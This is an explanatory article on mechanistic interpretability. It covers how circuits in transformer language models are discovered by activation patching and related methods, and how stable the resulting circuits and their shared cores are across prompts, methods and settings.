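# Shared Cores and the Stability of Discovered Circuits in Neural Networks

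## What is a circuit, and what is the shared core of several circuits?

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that researchers hypothesize carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct a network's computations from its weights and internal values. Researchers found the early circuits by hand. Since 2023 they have also used algorithms that search a network and return the parts of a candidate circuit.

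Each search returns one circuit, and repeating the search with different prompts, another algorithm or other settings often returns a different circuit that may share few parts with the first. Researchers can respond by collecting many such circuits and reporting the parts that all or most of them share, called the shared core. How much researchers can learn about the network from a core depends on what the parts are and how each search picks them.

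### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these components communicate through the residual stream, a running sum kept at each position. Every head and MLP takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. At the end, the network converts the sum into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine how probable each token is as the next one.

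The residual stream is a sum, so the input to a head in the tenth layer is the original token vector plus the outputs of every component in the previous nine layers. A researcher can treat each term in this sum as a separate connection. The network is then a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each component to every later one that can receive its output, however many layers apart they are.

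GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. The usual version of its graph has 32,491 edges, a count given in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) that can be checked by hand. If the layers are numbered b = 0 to 11, a head in layer b can receive input from 1 + 13b sources, which are the token vector and the 13 components of each earlier layer. Each head has three separate inputs (the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies), so the 12 heads of a layer have 36(1 + 13b) incoming edges. The MLP block can receive input from the same sources and from the 12 heads of its own layer, and the final output can receive input from all 156 components and the token vector. Across all layers, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP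 blocks and 157 into the output.

A circuit is a subset of these edges or, in older work, of the components. It is usually very small. For example, an early automated search selected 68 edges for the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The same network can also be represented by other graphs, such as one whose nodes are single neurons or one with a separate node for each head at each token position. A circuit in one graph has no direct counterpart in another.

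### One activation patching experiment

A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. The network receives a text such as "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

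Researchers find out which edges this result depends on by using activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the corresponding value from another.

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds the network the sentence above and records the logit difference and the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds it an altered sentence from which the relevant information is missing. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, change the second "John" to a third name: "Mary and John went to the shop, Sally gave a drink to". Neither of the first two names now occurs twice, Mary and John become about equally likely, and the logit difference falls to around zero.
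3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the clean sentence again, but on one edge, say from head A to head B, substitutes what A produced in the corrupted run. B works with the altered input and everything after B follows from that, while all other components still receive A's clean output.

The effect of the edge is the clean logit difference minus the patched one, averaged over many sentences. If the clean value is 3.5 and the patched value is 1.5, the effect is 2, and the task depends heavily on the edge. The effect is negative when patching raises the logit difference. Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the output and found a large drop in the logit difference for three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers, which attend to the right name and copy it. Patching two other heads caused a large increase, because they normally work against the right answer.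 Discovery methods therefore tend to rank edges by the size of the effect and ignore its sign.

A patching result reflects only what differs between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several corruptions for IOI and what each can detect. Substituting a third name picks out components that respond to a name occurring twice. Swapping the two names throughout gives "John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to". The correct answer is now John, but it is still the first name in the sentence, so this corruption picks out components that carry the name itself and misses those that carry its position. An edge that only conveys that a name comes next has nearly the same value in all these runs, so it scores near zero even though the network could hardly do the task without it.

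The direction of the patch also matters. The experiment above puts corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the behaviour needs the edge. A researcher can also put clean values into a corrupted run to test whether they restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show how much the results can differ. If a later component works whenever either of two heads supplies the signal, corrupting one head changes nothing, so an experimenter who corrupts them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Starting from a corrupted run, however, restoring either head restores the behaviour. If the later component needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does nothing.

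To test a whole circuit, researchers patch everything outside it at once. In Hanna and colleagues' version, each component receives the current output of its sources along edges in the circuit and their corrupted output along all other edges. The circuit is faithful if the network still behaves as before. To compare tasks, they rescale the circuit's score m to (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b is the full network's score on clean inputs and b′ is its score on corrupted inputs. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full network, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. They looked for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges, about 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small, that recover at least 85% of performance. A set of edges is sufficient for a task if the network still performs it with all other edges ablated, and necessary if the task fails once the set itself is ablated, and a set can be either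 one without the other.

### Three ways to ablate

Ablation means replacing the activation of a component or an edge to see what depends on it. Researchers disagree about what to replace it with. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and object that zero is an arbitrary value. They argue that later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant, so removing it can break the network for reasons unrelated to the task.

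Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This erases whatever varies within the set and preserves whatever is constant. If a head outputs a name, the average still indicates that there is a name, but not which one. The reference set therefore has to lack the information under study. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still indicate that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

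Resample ablation replaces an activation with one from another actual input, as in the patched run above. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues prefer it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) because zeros and averages can both be values that the network never produces in normal use. Hanna and colleagues also use it, though they expect mean ablation to give similar results. Under resampling, the choice of altered inputs (the corruption distribution) is part of the definition of the circuit, because an edge counts as important only relative to the values that replace its own.

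### How the discovery methods choose edges

Patching 32,491 edges one at a time is slow, and it is impractical in larger models. It also doesn't specify how to turn a list of effects into a circuit. The main families of methods differ in how they address these two problems.

ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn. It makes a removal permanent if this moves the network's output probabilities further from the original by less than a threshold τ. Each decision depends on earlier removals, so the order of testing can change the result, and Conmy and colleagues report one case where it did.

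Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) multiply the difference between each edge's corrupted and clean activations by the slope of the metric at the clean activation, then keep the k edges with the largest results. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The estimates are rough, with an R² of only 0.27 against the true patching effects on a task about completing Python documentation. One cause of error is that the metric can be flat at the clean activation but change closer to the corrupted one. EAP-IG, a variant by Hanna and colleagues, averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs (five in their experiments).

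A third family of methods learns the circuit by training. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) freezes the network's weights and gives each edge a mask between 0 and 1 that blends its clean activation with its corrupted one. The masks are trained to reproduce the full network's output while a penalty pushes as many as possible to 0. Each mask is then rounded to 0 or 1, which removes or keeps the edge. Because the masks are trained together, whether one edge is kept depends on the others.

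Attribution graphs use learned features as nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a substitute for the MLP blocks made of these features, which are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, with the attention patterns held fixed, one feature's direct contribution to another is linear, equal to the first feature's activation times a connection weight. They prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Each graph describes a single prompt, and its features come from a particular training run, so counting the edges two graphs share makes sense only if both use the same set of features.

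### From several circuits to a core

All four families end by applying some kind of cut-off, and none shows that the edges it keeps are the only ones that would have worked. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers most of the performance and depends on the method used to find it. It is safer to call the result of one run a candidate circuit and to ask how several candidates relate.

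Three discovery runs on the same network might return the circuits A = {1, 2, 3, 4}, B = {1, 2, 3, 5} and C = {1, 2, 6, 7}, where each number labels an edge. The usual measure of agreement between two candidate circuits is their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either. A and B share three of five edges, so their overlap is 0.60. A and C share two of six, as do B and C, so each of those pairs has an overlap of 0.33. The average over the three pairs is 0.42.

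Overlap compares candidates two at a time. To find a core, we instead record each edge's inclusion frequency, which is the fraction of candidates that contain it.

| Edge | Found in | Inclusion frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1.00 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 1.00 |
| 3 | A, B | 0.67 |
| 4 | A | 0.33 |
| 5 | B | 0.33 |
| 6 | C | 0.33 |
| 7 | C | 0.33 |

The strict core, the edges present in every candidate, is {1, 2}. The majority core, the edges present in more than half, is {1, 2, 3}. The union has all seven edges, and the five outside the strict core are contingent, meaning that only some runs found them.

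A core depends heavily on which candidates are in the collection. If a fourth run returns {1, 8, 9, 10}, the strict core shrinks to {1}, and edge 3, now in exactly half of the candidates, drops out of the majority core. Adding candidates can never enlarge a strict core, and a single unusual run can empty it. No search returned the original core, {1, 2}, as a circuit. Each of the first three candidates may have passed a faithfulness test with its four edges, but the two edges they share are untested as a circuit until someone runs them alone.

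Published papers differ in how they classify edges by frequency. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, calls an edge stable if more than 90% of runs include it, borderline between 50 and 90%, and unstable below that. *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear across a chosen family of configurations. It cautions that this frequency depends on that family, so a value of 0.9 does not mean that the edge has a 90% chance of belonging to the true circuit.

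### How much overlap would chance produce?

An average overlap of 0.42 would be hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated circuits score. Take two circuits of k edges each, drawn at random from a graph of E edges. Any given edge of the second circuit has a chance of k/E of also being in the first, so the two share k × k/E = k²/E edges on average. The union then has about 2k − k²/E edges, the two sizes added together less the overlap. Dividing the shared edges by the union gives

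(k²/E) / (2k − k²/E) = k / (2E − k).

The result approximates the average ratio by dividing one average by another. For circuits of 200 edges in GPT-2 small, it is 200/(64,982 − 200), or about 0.003. Two random circuits of that size share between one and two edges on average. For circuits of 500 edges, the result is about 0.008.

A core is even less likely to arise by chance. The expected number of edges common to three random circuits is k³/E², which is less than 0.01 for k = 200. A strict core of even two edges across three independent runs would be far more than expected by chance.

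This chance level is so low, though, that nearly any real search will exceed it. Mahale found an average overlap about 45 times the chance level and still concluded that this was not impressive. Edges drawn at random mostly do not connect to one another, whereas a usable circuit has to lead from the input to the output, and so must include at least one of the 157 edges into the output. Random circuits that connected the input to the output would probably overlap more than the formula k/(2E − k) predicts, so the formula gives a minimum for comparison.

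Size also affects the Jaccard overlap directly. If one candidate has 100 edges and another contains all of them plus 300 more, their overlap is only 0.25. A low average overlap can therefore result from different cut-offs as well as different choices of edges, so any report of the average needs to include the candidates' sizes.

### Three kinds of variation

When researchers call a circuit unstable, they may mean that it changes with the prompts, the analyst's choices or the network. Low overlap between circuits means something different in each case.

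Discovered circuits vary with the prompts because each search uses only a finite sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's importance as its average effect over all the inputs that represent the task. A different sample gives a different average, and a small shift can move an edge across the threshold, so a slight change in the scores can change the circuit substantially. The researchers measure this variation by resampling the original dataset with replacement 100 times and repeating the whole search on each new dataset. The variation should shrink as the number of prompts grows. *Certified Circuits* (2026) explicitly separates this problem from whether one fixed circuit keeps working on altered inputs. A circuit can keep working on altered inputs even if the search would have returned a different circuit from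 slightly different data.

The discovered circuit can vary with the analyst's choices even when the network and the prompts are fixed. Mahale defines a specification as one complete set of choices: the discovery objective, the ablation, the corruption distribution, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant, the sampling seed and the level of detail of the written statement that the analyst derives from the circuit. The sampling seed only determines which prompts are drawn, so it belongs with variation over prompts. Collecting more data does not remove the variation caused by the other choices. If mean ablation and resampling favour different edges, they will still do so with a million prompts, because they test the network in different ways. The corruption distribution is a borderline case, which Méloux and colleagues list with the data in one place and with the method in another.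 It fits better among the analyst's choices, since each corruption traces a different property of the task.

Some searches also involve randomness, such as the random numbers used in training edge masks. Two runs with identical prompts and settings can then find different circuits, and *Seeing Through Circuits* describes how small differences between similar components can compound into larger ones. Repeating the identical run shows how much of the variation comes from this randomness alone.

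One way to vary the network is to retrain it from a new random seed. Jaccard overlap can't be applied directly to the resulting circuits, because the number attached to a head is an accident of training. The heads of a layer operate in parallel and add their outputs, as Elhage and colleagues stress, so swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Two networks could therefore run the same algorithm and share no numbered edge, so a researcher has to match their components by what they do before counting what they share.

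## How much do circuits change when only the prompts change?

If a circuit changes when a researcher draws new prompts but keeps the network, discovery method and all settings fixed, there are two possible reasons. The new prompts may give slightly different averages for the same underlying effects, which is sampling noise, or the network may process some prompts by a different route. Using more prompts reduces the noise but doesn't remove a real difference between routes.

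### An edge's effect as an average over prompts

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation, in which the target is an edge's average effect over all the prompts that represent the task. If s(e, x) is the effect of edge e on prompt x, this average is

μ(e) = E[s(e, X)],

where X is a prompt drawn at random from the task's distribution. A search can only estimate this mean by averaging over a sample of n prompts:

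m(e) = (s(e, x₁) + … + s(e, xₙ)) / n.

If an edge's effect has standard deviation σ across prompts, an estimate averaged over n prompts is typically off by about σ/√n. Méloux and colleagues express the spread as a coefficient of variation, σ/|μ|, where μ is the mean effect. In GPT-2 small it is about 0.5 for exact effects, measured by ablating edges one at a time, and often above 1 for EAP's estimates. So some of the spread exists because edges matter more on some prompts than on others, and EAP's approximation adds to it.

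When a search uses a cut-off, these small errors produce different circuits. For example, a search might keep every edge with an average effect above 0.10. If three edges each have a coefficient of variation of 1, and the averages follow a normal distribution, the search keeps each edge with the following probability.

| True mean effect | Kept with 100 prompts | Kept with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
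| 0.20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.11 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 0.09 | 13% | under 0.1% |

With 100 prompts, the last two edges appear in some runs but not others, although their scores are always close to the cut-off. The first edge appears in almost every run. If sampling noise were the only source of variation, a strict core would consist of edges that score well above the cut-off, and the contingent edges would be those that score close to it.

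### Bootstrap samples, new datasets and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. They used EAP-IG on three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than (completing a range of years with a later year), and subject-verb agreement (SVA), where the network must continue "The worker" with a singular verb.

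The researchers changed the prompts in three ways. They used the bootstrap, the resampling with replacement mentioned earlier, which repeats some prompts and omits others. They also generated new datasets for each task and paraphrased the existing prompts, except for SVA, whose grammatical construction made paraphrasing impractical. The table gives the mean Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits.

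| Task and network | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
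| Reported mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The reported means cover different sets of tasks because SVA has no paraphrases. Over the five combinations that all three columns share, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap looks even worse than in the reported means.

The perfect score for GPT-2 small on SVA is less impressive given that the circuit on the original dataset has only one edge. The other circuits found with the same method and patching from corrupted inputs are also small, with 7 to 26 edges on the original datasets, far fewer than the several hundred that Hanna and colleagues looked for. Overlap is a coarse measure for circuits this small. Two seven-edge circuits have an overlap of 0.75 if they differ in one edge and 0.40 if they differ in three.

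Overlap also varies widely between pairs of circuits. For Llama on IOI under the bootstrap, the mean overlap is 0.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.33. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues saw several peaks in the distribution of overlaps and suggest that the search can arrive at any of several distinct circuits, each of them stable. The search procedure might also contribute to this variation. It starts with the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more until a path connects the input to the output, so the presence of one edge can determine how far the search continues.

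High overlap between circuits did not guarantee that they were faithful to the full network's behaviour. On new subject-verb agreement (SVA) datasets, the Llama circuits had an overlap of 0.80, but their predictions differed from the full network's on 77% of prompts.

### Why did the bootstrap score lowest?

A bootstrap resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average, but in theory it is no harsher a test than collecting new data. The averages from two resamples of a dataset differ by about as much as the averages from two new datasets of the same size, with a variance of roughly 2σ²/n for the difference in both cases. This is why statisticians can use the bootstrap as a substitute for new data. So something other than the repeated prompts probably accounts for much of the gap between 0.43 and 0.75.

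One likely cause is that the prompts came from different sources. For IOI and Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues took the original datasets from Hanna and colleagues but produced the new ones with separate generators. On IOI, Llama's circuit disagreed with the full network on 65% of the original prompts. The figure was 66% under the bootstrap and 15% on the new datasets. The high error was therefore present before any resampling, although Méloux and colleagues take it as a sign that resampling produces less faithful circuits.

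For SVA, where Méloux and colleagues describe only one generator, the gap in overlap is much smaller, at 0.66 against 0.80 for Llama and 0.69 against 0.77 for the Instruct version. Greater-Than fits this explanation less well. Llama's circuits had similar error rates on both kinds of data (21% and 24%), yet their overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.74. A difference in dataset size could cause such a rise, since averages vary less in larger samples, but they don't report the sizes.

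The bootstrap figures are still evidence that a circuit found with one of these original datasets is uncertain, but they are weak evidence that resampling changes circuits more than fresh data would.

### Larger samples and better scores

Changing the sample size tests for sampling noise more directly. *Seeing Through Circuits* does this for image classifiers, using a method that removes edges one at a time, much as ACDC does. For each of ten image classes, such as "church" or "golf ball", the researchers drew 20 samples at each of five sizes (8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 images) and used each sample to search for a circuit. The mean overlap between circuits for the same class rose steadily with the number of images.

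The overlap between circuits of the same class was still only 0.6 to 0.8. In the runs with 128 images, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the searches for their class. Edges that start at attention heads were much less stable than the rest, and most of those leading to other attention heads or to MLP blocks appeared in fewer than half of the runs. *Seeing Through Circuits* attributes the disagreement between runs to real redundancy, where several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. That may be right, but the overlap was still rising at the largest sample size, so some of the disagreement at 128 images could be noise that a larger sample would remove.

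Another way to reduce noise is to score the edges better. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a variant of EAP-IG called conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Both methods move from the corrupted input to the clean one in K steps and take the slope g of the metric with respect to an edge's activation a at each, but they combine the slopes differently:

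EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP: g_0 × (a_1 − a_0) + … + g_{K−1} × (a_K − a_{K−1})

EAP-IG weights the slopes at all steps equally, whereas CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation moved during that step. Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, with a constant slope of 2, and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second, with a constant slope of 0. The metric changes by 1.8, which is the score CEAP gives the edge. EAP-IG gives it (1 − 0) × (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

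Wu and colleagues prove that when the metric is a sum of separate branches, the exact version of CEAP's score always ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the metric. In the same case, the exact version of EAP-IG's score can rank two branches in the wrong order. A real transformer also combines its components in other ways, so the proof doesn't cover the whole network. They argue that the proof is still informative because any smooth function is, to a first approximation, such a sum.

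To test whether CEAP gives more stable circuits, Wu and colleagues started with about 10,000 prompts per task, drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement, and compared the six possible pairs of resulting circuits. They did this for two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were comparably faithful. Better edge ranking plausibly explains the extra stability, but Wu and colleagues have not proved this, because the theorem is about ranking edges and puts no limit on variance.

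### Do different templates use different circuits?

In these comparisons, Wu and colleagues ran a separate circuit search for each template, a fixed sentence frame with slots for names, nouns or numbers. They had found that prompts from different templates can give very different circuits, even when a person would consider the task the same.

They showed this by using CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from one task, spread over several templates. They chose a circuit size at which the average deviation from perfect faithfulness was below 0.2. For GPT-2 small on SVA, the templates formed two clearly separate groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues also report that circuits depend on the template in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on all three tasks.

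This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues cite that work as showing that paraphrases can produce dramatically different circuits, which is a stronger description than its averages support. The two experiments differ, though, because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits that each came from a whole dataset. If every paraphrased dataset contains a similar mixture of wordings, their circuits can remain similar even though individual wordings use different edges.

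The faithfulness score can be misleading on a single prompt because its denominator, the change in the full network's output between the corrupted and clean inputs, is close to zero on some prompts. Wu and colleagues describe an SVA prompt on which a 31-edge circuit deviated from perfect faithfulness by 0.267 and a larger circuit by about 80. They attribute such extreme values mainly to dividing by a small number. A poor score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is missing important edges.

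Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers may never find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because circuits differ between templates and a task can appear in countless templates. Their preprint says that finding one "may be challenging", whereas the abstract in the ICML listing of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible. The evidence supports the weaker wording better, because the SVA templates fell into only two groups, and a new template might well join one of them. Whether a comprehensive account is feasible depends on how quickly the number of groups grows as researchers add templates.

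Wu and colleagues give a reason for caution about circuits found with a limited set of prompts. One circuit promoted plural verbs on one prompt, but when they patched it on another, the network favoured singular verbs.

They also tested whether a network trained to have few nonzero weights would use one circuit for all templates. They gave two coding tasks, one involving single and double quotation marks, to sparse models trained on computer code. The models still used different circuits for different templates. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks, and on the quotation-mark task the two increases were comparable. The greater overlap between templates may only mean that a smaller network has to reuse more of its parts for everything.

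Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different kind of method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, extracts a circuit from a single forward pass without patching, so its circuits don't depend on the choice of corrupted prompts. On IOI, the circuits for individual prompts formed well-defined clusters. Attention heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as distinct mechanisms for identifying the right name. Because two such different methods agree, the clusters are less likely to be an artifact of patching.

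Franco and colleagues also tested the IOI task in four languages. The network used the same components across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. Counting shared components would not reveal this difference, so finding the same components across prompts doesn't by itself show that the mechanism is the same.

### What does a core over mixed prompts describe?

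Suppose a task has two families of prompts in equal numbers. Edges 1 and 2 have an effect of 0.8 in both families. Edges 3 and 4 have an effect of 0.6 in the first family and none in the second, while edges 5 and 6 have no effect in the first and an effect of 0.6 in the second. Across all prompts, the average effect is still 0.8 for edges 1 and 2, but only 0.3 for each of the other four.

The search returns edges {1, 2} if the cut-off is 0.4 and all six edges if it is 0.2. Neither result is the circuit for any prompt in the dataset, since the first family uses {1, 2, 3, 4} and the second uses {1, 2, 5, 6}. Adding prompts in the same proportions makes each result more stable without making it a better description of either family. An edge that helps in one family and hurts equally in the other would average to zero, so the search would omit it.

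The mixture also adds to the variation between samples. If a fraction p of the prompts comes from the first family, the variance of an edge's effect is

p σ₁² + (1 − p) σ₂² + p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂)²,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the edge's mean effects in the two families, and σ₁² and σ₂² are its variances within them. The last term comes from the difference between the families. For edges 3 to 6 in the example it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.09, even if the effect never varies within a family. Random samples contain different shares of each family, so these edges' scores move from run to run. Researchers can remove this part of the sampling variation by fixing the number of prompts from each family, but the average will still combine two mechanisms.

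A better approach is to search each family separately and compare the overlap within families with the overlap between them. If both are low and rise with more data, noise is a good explanation. If overlap is high within families but stays low between them, the network probably uses different edges for each family. A researcher can then report one core per family, along with the edges those cores share. *Seeing Through Circuits* does something similar with image classes. It compares each class's strict core, the edges present in every run, and finds much more overlap between dog breeds than between unrelated classes.

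This requires knowing the families in advance, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no principled way to tell which templates will use the same circuit. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage one circuit. But this definition makes a task's circuit consistent across its prompts automatically. Consistency can be tested only if researchers form the groups using some prompts and then check whether new prompts from the same templates behave as predicted.

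### Stability as a property of the network

Differences between prompts can also be informative about the network itself. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines circuit stability as a model's ability to apply a consistent reasoning process, its circuit, across various inputs. Instability in this sense is a property of the model, whereas Méloux and colleagues study instability in the estimate. Sun formally defines stability and circuit equivalence, and concludes from three case studies that stability, or the lack of it, can characterise and predict different aspects of how well a model generalises.

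Wu and colleagues give a reason to expect a link between circuit overlap and generalisation. A person can solve every version of the IOI task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and giving the other. A network that uses a separate circuit for each template has learned several procedures where one would do, and it may have none that works for an unfamiliar template. But different circuits don't always mean poor generalisation, since a network could have several routes that all work well on new inputs. Low overlap is also weak evidence about the model until researchers know how much the results of two searches on the same kind of prompt would differ. With a small sample, a network that uses the same edges for every prompt could still appear unstable.

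## How much do circuits change with the method, threshold, ablation and corruption?

After fixing the network and the prompts, a researcher still has to choose how to score edges, what to replace their activations with and how many edges to keep. These choices can change a circuit for two reasons. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes an estimand, the quantity that would answer a question if computed exactly, from an estimator, a procedure that approximates it from data.

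Edge attribution patching (EAP) and exact patching both estimate the average effect of patching an edge, so if they rank the edges differently, at least one ranking is wrong. Replacing the activation with zero measures a different quantity, so it could lead to a different circuit even if neither search made any errors.

### Thousands of specifications for one task

Mahale's study of August 2026 varied seven choices at once: the discovery objective (the rule for scoring edges), the ablation, the corruption distribution, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the sampling seed. Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. Combining the options gave 15,840 specifications for finding the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Mahale publicly pre-registered the design before the main run, which prevented choosing options afterwards to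 make the circuits look unstable.

Only 7,561 specifications yielded a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short structured statement, of the kind a company might file as technical documentation under the EU AI Act. The statement describes features such as the circuit's size class and the band of layers it occupies. The program always gives the same statement for the same circuit, so any difference between statements must come from the circuits. The statements are much coarser than lists of edges, so two circuits with no edges in common can produce the same statement.

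Even so, the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications, and the most common statement accounted for only 41.1% of the circuits. The mean Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.14 and the median about 0.04.

Mahale then compared only specifications that shared one choice. Fixing the metric had the largest effect, but the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs. Fixing the sampling seed had almost no effect. Standardising any single choice would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

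These comparisons can hide the effect of a single choice because the other six also vary. If two specifications differ in their metric and ablation, giving them the same seed will rarely make their statements agree. Varying only the seed would be a better test of sampling noise. But Mahale used only five seeds, so each such group contains at most five circuits, and the study's confidence interval method fails in groups that small.

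### The effect of circuit size

Much of the 73.2% comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. The threshold rule selected anywhere from 10 to 10,000 edges, and each statement includes the circuit's size class, so circuits in different size classes have different statements. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the share of pairs with different statements fell to about 27%. This was a larger drop than from fixing any one of the seven choices.

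| Edges in circuit | Number of circuits | Statements differ, discovered circuits | Statements differ, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

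Accounting for size also reverses the comparison with random circuits. Among circuits of the same size, discovered circuits lead to different statements 27% of the time, and random ones 42%. When all sizes are pooled, discovered circuits lead to different statements more often than random ones. The pooled result is misleading because all random circuits with 1,000 or more edges lead to the same statement, presumably because so many random edges are spread over the whole network.

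The 27% is an average over very different cases. Almost nine in ten of the equal-size pairs are pairs of circuits with 10 or 10,000 edges, and the statements differ in 45% of the 10-edge pairs and none of the 10,000-edge pairs. Every circuit at the two largest sizes leads to the same statement, and without those sizes about 45% of equal-size pairs differ. So for the small circuits that researchers usually want, the statements are much less stable than the 27% suggests.

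The median overlap of 0.04 is weak evidence that the searches disagree about which edges matter, because the circuits differ so much in size. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't have an overlap above 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller. If the smaller circuit in every pair lay wholly inside the larger one, the median would still be only 0.05. Mahale does have separate evidence that the circuits behave differently, since they agreed barely more than chance on which prompts they got right.

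The study is also limited by having one author, one network and one task. Mahale discarded 52% of the specifications, and the discards were uneven, so some metrics have more weight than others in the pooled results. One of the seven discovery objectives documented in the software library does not run on the IOI task. Mahale pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M, with a grid of 924 combinations, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

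### Changing one setting at a time

Méloux and colleagues tested fewer settings, so the effect of each is easier to see. They ran seven configurations of EAP and its variants on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.09 on Greater-Than and 0.07 on IOI, which they take as a sign that the variants do not converge on the same circuit.

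The circuits in this comparison have only 3 to 33 edges, so the overlap between them depends on a few edges. The overlap of 0.07 comes from a nine-edge circuit that shares one edge with a six-edge circuit. The IOI circuits also disagree with the full network on 69 to 82% of prompts, so low overlap among them is not strong evidence that circuits which reproduce the network's behaviour would also overlap little.

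Two of the IOI configurations returned the same six edges. This circuit disagreed with the full network on 69% of prompts when the researchers replaced activations outside it with values from corrupted inputs, and on 82% when they used averages for each token position. Because the edges were the same, the difference must come from the ablation method.

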